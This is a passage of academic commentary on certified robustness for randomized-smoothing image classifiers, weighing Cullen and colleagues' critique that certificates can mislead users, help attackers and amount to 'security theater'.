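That conclusion is too strong if the user can assume a limit on the attack's size. Suppose an attacker has changed the smoothed classifier's label by moving a picture by 0.3. A sound certificate at the altered picture must have a radius below 0.3, because the original picture is 0.3 away and has a different label. A user who expects perturbations of at most 0.5, and accepts only labels with a certified radius of at least 0.5, will reject every successful attack within that limit, apart from sampling errors, without needing to know the true class or the original picture.

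Under this rule, the user would accept a correct label on only 71% of genuine pictures for the ImageNet system with diffusion denoising at σ = 0.25. An attacker could also push good pictures below the threshold so that the user rejects them. The rule assumes a limit on the size of the perturbation, but nobody enforces that limit. Cullen and colleagues are right that an attacker may use a larger perturbation, or one that the ℓ2 norm measures badly. They add that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret, because a ball of that size contains many other genuine inputs in some datasets and none in others.

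They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. A certificate remains true if an attacker sees it, but it can shorten the search outside the ball. Hiding certificates gives little protection when the label interface is public, because an attacker who knows σ and has the same denoiser can count the labels and calculate the radius.

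They discuss the objection that partial protection is still better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other security measures, making certificates "security theater". They support this claim about users' behavior by analogy with privacy technology, without evidence from users of certified models. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects what users expect.
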